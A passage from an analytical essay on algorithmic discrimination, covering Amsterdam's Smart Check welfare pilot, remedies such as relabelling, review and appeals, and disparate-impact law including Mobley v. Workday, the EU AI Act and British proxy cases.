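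Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of many equally accurate models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company that makes some effort can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than its current one, though finding the least discriminatory one is difficult. Building a different type of model isn't always enough because, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains, two models can work in different ways and still reach the same decisions.

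In the hospital study of the care programme, which involved real patients, a model trained on avoidable costs worked better for a health system that wanted savings than one trained on total costs. It also selected more Black patients. The improvement came from a better label, so a search among models trained on total costs might have missed it.

A search could go on indefinitely, since the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a stopping problem, in which a firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in harm is large enough. Suppose equally accurate models have gaps in selection rates spread evenly between 0 and 10 percentage points. If the best model so far has a gap of *g* points, the next has a *g*/10 chance of beating it, by *g*/2 points on average, so the expected improvement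 is *g*²/20. That is 1.8 points when the gap is 6 but only 0.2 when it is 2. A firm that requires an expected improvement of more than 0.2 points to train another model should therefore stop once the gap is down to 2.

Luck can also make a search look more successful than it was. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and each is measured with an independent error of typically 2 points. The one that measures best will appear to have almost no gap. The firm should therefore test its chosen model on people whose data was not used in the search. If the label is flawed, equal accuracy means only that the models predict that label equally well.

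### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system for checking welfare applications and gave outsiders unusual access to it. Caseworkers review each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of incorrect applications and avoid bias. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

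The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs, and used 15 inputs, including assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted the firm Deloitte and measured the bias of its own caseworkers for comparison.

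The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It wrote that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. An independent analysis by journalists, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives several measures of the first model's bias.

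| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% worse off by that measure and 70% worse off by the last, but Dutch applicants were worse off by the third.

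The choice also limited what a correction could achieve. Judging by the figures, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. The city would have met its own standard by reducing the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%. But a non-Dutch person with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person.

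The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation. This removed most of the gap by nationality in the test data, so the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

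| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test data | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the bias reversed. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

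The model failed partly because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If that were the only difference between the training data and real applications, the model's cut-off score of 0.56 would have meant only a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation. The cut-off would have had to be about 0.94 to mean a 56% chance. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cut-off was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

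The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would give a *z* of only 1.4. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, *z* would be 2.1, which is harder to attribute to chance. Reweighting can also overshoot. In one of the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, a model's gap in miss rates went from almost zero to 4.3 points after reweighting.

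Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

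### Correct it further or leave it to people

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Supporters can point out that the city knew how to fix the cut-off and had corrected for only one characteristic. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, notes that stopping the pilot was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff.

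Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the problems were unfixable. He warned that correcting for nationality would not protect people in several groups at once, such as migrant women. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of Dutch men, 20% of Dutch women, 20% of migrant men and 10% of migrant women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 15% for each sex and for each nationality, so an audit of one characteristic at a time would find no disparity. The city could check all four groups, but each further division leaves fewer people in each group.

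De Zwart also questions whether a government may use records of past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. The same question applies to all predictive decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization*, cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), addresses it by examining the legitimacy of algorithms that optimise predictive accuracy. There are three general objections to such decisions: a prediction doesn't show whether acting on it will help, its label may not match the goal, and the person affected may be unable to contest it.

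One reply is that these problems affect human judgement too. A caseworker also relies on past cases and may be unable to explain a suspicion. Analysts can at least test a model on thousands of cases before anyone uses it. Another reply is that predictive tools differ in what they judge. Smart Check looked for errors in applications people had already submitted, which investigators could check. A bail tool predicts what someone will do if released, and nobody can check that prediction for a person who stays in jail. De Zwart's objection to judging future behaviour is therefore stronger for bail than for Smart Check. But the city admitted that Smart Check's label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation, so the facts it relied on were less certain than they seemed.

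The pilot's results justify stopping this model, even if the new bias was partly chance, because it burdened applicants with more investigations and hardly improved the detection of errors. A further trial could have been run without consequences for applicants, as the first test was. The results don't rule out another algorithm doing this task fairly.

The case for leaving the task to caseworkers is also incomplete, because the city has several times postponed the report it promised on human bias in the welfare process. De Zwart suggests using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake there might lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

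### Whether human review and appeals help

Many organisations respond to criticism of a system by adding human review. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three stages of review. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. The entry doesn't report how many mistakes these employees caught.

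In the hospital study, which provides the best evidence on human review, doctors could enrol patients whom the software had ranked too low, but their choices hardly changed the Black share of those enrolled. That is one programme, and doctors elsewhere might do better. Reviewers are more likely to help when they have information the system lacks, enough time to use it and the authority to overrule the score. They also need to see some of the people the system passed over, because they can't find the cases it missed if they see only those it flagged.

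An organisation can test its own reviewers by withholding the score from a random half of their cases and comparing their mistakes on the two halves. If reviewers do no better with the score than without it, the system isn't improving their decisions. If they nearly always agree with the score when they can see it but often disagree when they can't, they are mostly deferring to it.

Appeals bring in evidence that neither the system nor the reviewer had, but they help only people who know about the decision and have the means to challenge it. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. If 40 people in group A and 10 in group B appeal, and all of them win, 60 people in group A and 90 in group B are still wrongly refused, so appeals have made the errors unequal. Someone relying on the appeal records would also conclude that the system made four times as many mistakes about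 group A. An organisation therefore needs to check a random sample of refusals that nobody contested.

### Choosing a remedy

Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, recommend asking whether a predictive task is legitimate before building anything. The same question comes first after an audit, because a correction can only improve a system that has a defensible purpose. The people responsible can then work through these steps:

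1. **Limit the harm.** If wrong decisions are serious or hard to reverse, stop acting on the system's output during the repair. It can still run in the background so that analysts can test changes.
2. **Change the label** if people with equal scores differ on an outcome closer to the goal. Do this before adding any constraint that uses the label.
3. **Gather data** if the label is sound but outcomes or relevant inputs are missing for some people. More records from the same biased source won't help.
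4. **Search for a better model, then constrain it** if the label and data are sound but a gap remains. Choose what to equalise by the harm it prevents, and report each group's error rates before and after, so that nobody mistakes a loss for one group for a gain for the other.
5. **Add human review** where reviewers have information the system can't use, and measure whether they reduce mistakes.
6. **Offer an appeal** whatever else changes. Give people the reason for the decision and the evidence behind it, and let someone with the power to reverse it hear the case.
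7. **Withdraw the system** if no available label fits the goal, if a live trial shows no benefit over the existing process, or if the remaining harm is too great for any benefit to justify.

Every corrected system needs a new trial on current cases, because Smart Check looked fair on the test data but failed in use. The organisation also has to reopen the old system's decisions, since correcting the model doesn't help people who have already been refused. If the organisation withdraws the system, it should audit the replacement in the same way, even if people make all the decisions.

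## Meeting the legal duties

An organisation may also have to defend its system's rejections in court. American and European law both distinguish intended discrimination from neutral rules with unequal effects. Refusing to hire women is disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in Europe. Requiring every applicant to be at least 1.8 metres tall excludes far more women than men. Unless the employer can justify that requirement, it is disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in Europe.

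Harm from learned proxies usually counts as disparate impact or indirect discrimination, because nobody decided to treat a group worse. The employer with 250 training places asked only for accurate predictions of hours, and the system learned to use the shift code. The classification would be different if an analyst had chosen an input because it reveals race.

### The order of proof

The American rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The company lost, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

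In 1991 Congress wrote an order of proof into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. It has three steps, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memo, sets out:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes an unequal effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
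3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a less unequal effect.

Suppose women in the training example make up 80% of part-time staff and 40% of full-time staff, and are as likely as men to benefit from training.

| How the employer ranks staff | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
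| Predicted hours of training | 100 of 480 (20.8%) | 150 of 520 (28.8%) | 0.72 |
| Share of offered hours taken up | 120 of 480 (25%) | 130 of 520 (25%) | 1 |

The first row satisfies step 1. The ratio is below four-fifths, and *z* is 2.9. At step 2 the employer could argue that people who attended many courses last year will make good use of more. A court might accept that. But the second row gives the worker a strong case at step 3, because ranking by take-up sends every place to someone who would benefit greatly and also removes the gap. The difficulty is that only the employer knows how many hours it offered to whom. (An employer that has searched for a less discriminatory model holds the same kind of evidence.)

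European law places a heavier burden on the employer. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the employer must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A rule isn't necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the employer has to address alternatives in its defence. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in a 1986 case about Bilka, a German department store chain that excluded many part-time workers from its company pension. If the exclusion affected far more women than men, Bilka had to show that it met a real business need.

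American law on age discrimination is easier on employers, who can defend a practice with an unequal effect by showing that it relies on a reasonable factor other than age. This defence matters for the best-known lawsuit over hiring software, where the largest group of claimants so far is suing over age.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday over his repeated job rejections, is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. A reader can infer his race, sex and approximate age from his CV, which lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, an all-male, historically Black college. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

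Workday argued that it only sells software and that the federal discrimination laws don't cover it. Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed in July 2024. Lin (2024) reasoned in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that the statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and that employers can't escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. If Workday's customers let its software reject applicants, as Mobley alleges, Workday could be their agent. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate.

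The agent theory matters in practice because a case against the vendor could cover everyone the same tools have screened, whereas a rejected applicant who sues one employer sees only that employer's records.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The standard at that stage is low. The judge looks mainly at the allegations, and certification only means that people get a notice and can join. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers gave its recommendations different weight. Lin found that the applicants still shared one central question, whether the recommendation system has an unequal effect on people over 40. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, whatever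 the outcome of any one application.

The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, the games-based software that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday told the court that this integration is a connector that only gives employers access to other companies' AI features. The pymetrics findings are therefore poor evidence about Workday's own features.

On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of an expanded complaint go ahead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The claims under California's employment discrimination law could proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. A disability claim by Jill Hughes could also proceed. She alleges that hiring tools can rely on signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest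 treatment and recovery. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* includes gaps in employment history among these signs. Lin allowed Hughes's claim on procedural grounds, finding that the new allegations fell within the changes she had already permitted, so the ruling doesn't show whether any tool works as Hughes alleges.

No court has found the allegations against Workday proved. All these rulings concern which claims may go forward, and on whose behalf.

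Workday says the claims are false, its customers control their own hiring and its technology looks only at job qualifications. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those people, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually, as Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) explains.

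Workday makes two arguments about the evidence. First, the data that the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age. Second, the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The missing ages are a serious problem for a claim that must first show an unequal effect. The comparison between employers is weaker than it looks. If employers rejected 95% of older applicants without the software and 98% with it, almost everyone would describe the same experience, but the software would have cut an older applicant's chances from 5% to 2%. Finding such an effect requires comparing rates, which requires the applicants' ages.

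### The federal government withdraws

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has stopped pursuing such claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). On 4 June 2026 the EEOC adopted a plan that prioritises cases of intentional discrimination.

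The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued its memo five days later. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that Title VII forbids only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Its reading changes all three steps:

| Step | Title VII as amended in 1991 | The memo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | The worker shows that a particular practice causes it | The worker must also rule out outside factors and other practices, from the first complaint onwards |
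| Justification | The employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity | The employer shows that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
| Alternative | The worker identifies an equally effective practice with less effect | The worker needs specific evidence that such a practice is available and equally effective |

Ranking staff by past training hours would almost certainly count as "helpful". Part-time staff would then depend entirely on step 3 and on records they don't have.

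The memo doesn't change Title VII. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue. But these plaintiffs have lost an ally that could investigate employers and demand their records. There were few lawsuits over AI hiring tools even before this change. Experts think one reason may be that many applicants don't know employers use them, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

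### State and local rules

Fourteen state attorneys general responded on 17 September 2026 with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed, and that practices with unjustified unequal effects remain unlawful. The guidance restates existing law and adds no duties.

Some states and cities have also made rules specifically for automated decisions:

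- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers also have to tell people that they use it.
- **California** has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.
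- **Connecticut** has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.
- **New York City** requires an independent bias audit of some hiring tools every year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

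New York's audit doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool could pass it and still have the effects that Mobley and Hughes allege.

### Whether to narrow the doctrine

The main argument for narrowing the disparate impact doctrine is that it pushes employers to discriminate in another way. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by throwing out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers face this dilemma constantly, because nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group. Reason's *DOJ Says Equal Opportunity Officials Pressured Employers Into Race-Based Discrimination* (2026) adds that the doctrine discouraged aptitude tests, which had let talented young people get good jobs without a degree.

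Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, two law professors, reply that the memo is wrong about how the standard of proof works and what the statute means, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Proving an unequal effect is only the first of three steps, and an employer with a good reason for its practice can win. The attorneys general argue that looking at effects also exposes well-disguised intent and unconscious prejudice. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee at the EEOC, objected to the agency's new plan because employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

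The worry about race-based decisions is strongest for corrections that treat people differently by group. Since 1991, Title VII has barred American employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, based on race or sex. An employer therefore can't use the separate cut-offs described in the previous section to correct a hiring test.

The worry is much weaker when an employer changes the label, because ranking staff by take-up applies one rule to everybody and serves the employer's own goal better. Some doubt remains, because the memo treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Before replacing the label, an employer would do well to record why the old one measured the goal badly.

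A test based on likely intent also suits software poorly. The more an employer leaves to a trained model, the harder it is to infer intent from the employer's conduct. The memo's test would still cover irrational practices with no plausible link to the job, but biased labels, such as hours of training, medical costs and managers' reviews, usually sound sensible. For learned proxies, the case for keeping the doctrine seems stronger to me, at least where a plaintiff can point to another label or input that would serve the employer equally well.

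### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, puts duties on developers before anyone complains. It classes systems as high-risk if they affect access to things like jobs, education, credit or public benefits, and its list includes software that targets job adverts. (The Dutch and French rulings on Meta's adverts relied on ordinary discrimination law instead.)

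Developers of high-risk systems have to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also

- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure,
- examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination,
- take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases,
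- identify gaps in the data and how to address them,
- and, if the system keeps learning in use, limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

The first of these comes close to a duty to think about label bias. The manufacturer of the care programme's software would have had to write down that it was using cost to measure need.

The Act also requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. But formal authority may achieve little, as the doctors' reviews in the hospital study suggest.

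These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Discrimination and data protection law apply in the meantime.

Checking for bias often requires the data that privacy law protects most. European data protection law generally prohibits processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 added one for high-risk systems. A developer may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention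 period ends. Data about sex, age and nationality aren't in this specially protected category, so organisations can use them to check for bias under the ordinary rules.

The duty to delete makes later checks harder. A developer who deleted ethnicity data after the first correction would have to collect it again, and justify doing so, to notice a reversal of bias like the one in Amsterdam's pilot.

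### Proxies in British law

British courts were dealing with proxies long before AI. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled that a council had directly discriminated against men by letting people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council had wanted to help pensioners, but the discrimination was still direct because pension age itself depended on sex. The distinction matters because British law generally lets an employer justify indirect discrimination, but not direct discrimination unless it is based on age.

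A looser proxy, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity, would normally fall under indirect discrimination. It is less clear how a court would treat a combination of inputs that happens to match one sex exactly in one dataset, such as being single and buying a car in the German loan data.

Public bodies in Britain have a further duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In its 2022 guidance on AI and this duty, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, expects public bodies to consider the effects on people with different protected characteristics before they adopt a system, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Leaving ethnicity out of the data doesn't meet the duty, because postcodes and other proxies can still produce an unequal effect.

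A public body can't leave checking for bias to its supplier either. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty in its use of live facial recognition, because it had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable but said it did not relieve the police of their duty.

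### Harms that a compliant audit would miss

An employer can meet every deadline and publish every required figure, and still exclude people. The table compares each cause of harm with an audit of selection rates like New York's, and with the legal duty that comes closest to covering it.

| Cause of harm | Would the audit find it? | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Biased label | It may find a gap, but not the cause | AI Act: state what the data should measure |
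| No outcomes for people nobody selected | No | AI Act: identify gaps in the data |
| Stand-in feature | Only if it creates a gap between groups the audit covers | Illinois: no zip codes as proxies |
| People who leave or never apply | No | AI Act: limit feedback in systems that keep learning |
| Opposite gaps in different jobs | Not if the audit pools them | Title VII: examine each practice |
| The same people rejected by every employer | No | None |

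Biased labels are the most worrying case because they can pass even the AI Act's more demanding checks. A developer can record that the software uses cost as a proxy for need, find that it predicts cost equally well for Black and white patients, and have complete documentation. Testing against a second outcome exposed the problem, but the Act doesn't prescribe that test.

The law does not cover repeated rejection because discrimination law compares protected groups, usually at one employer. People whom every system rejects may share nothing but their scores, and applicants who lose out because they wrote their own CVs have no protected characteristic to rely on.

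The same limit applies to the part-time staff. If women made up 48% of both the full-time and the part-time workforce, ranking by hours would select 25% of women and 25% of men. An audit by sex would find no disparity, even though none of the 200 part-time employees were selected. In Britain and the EU, those employees could use laws that protect part-time workers. American federal law has no equivalent, so there they would have to persuade the employer that it had chosen the wrong thing to predict.
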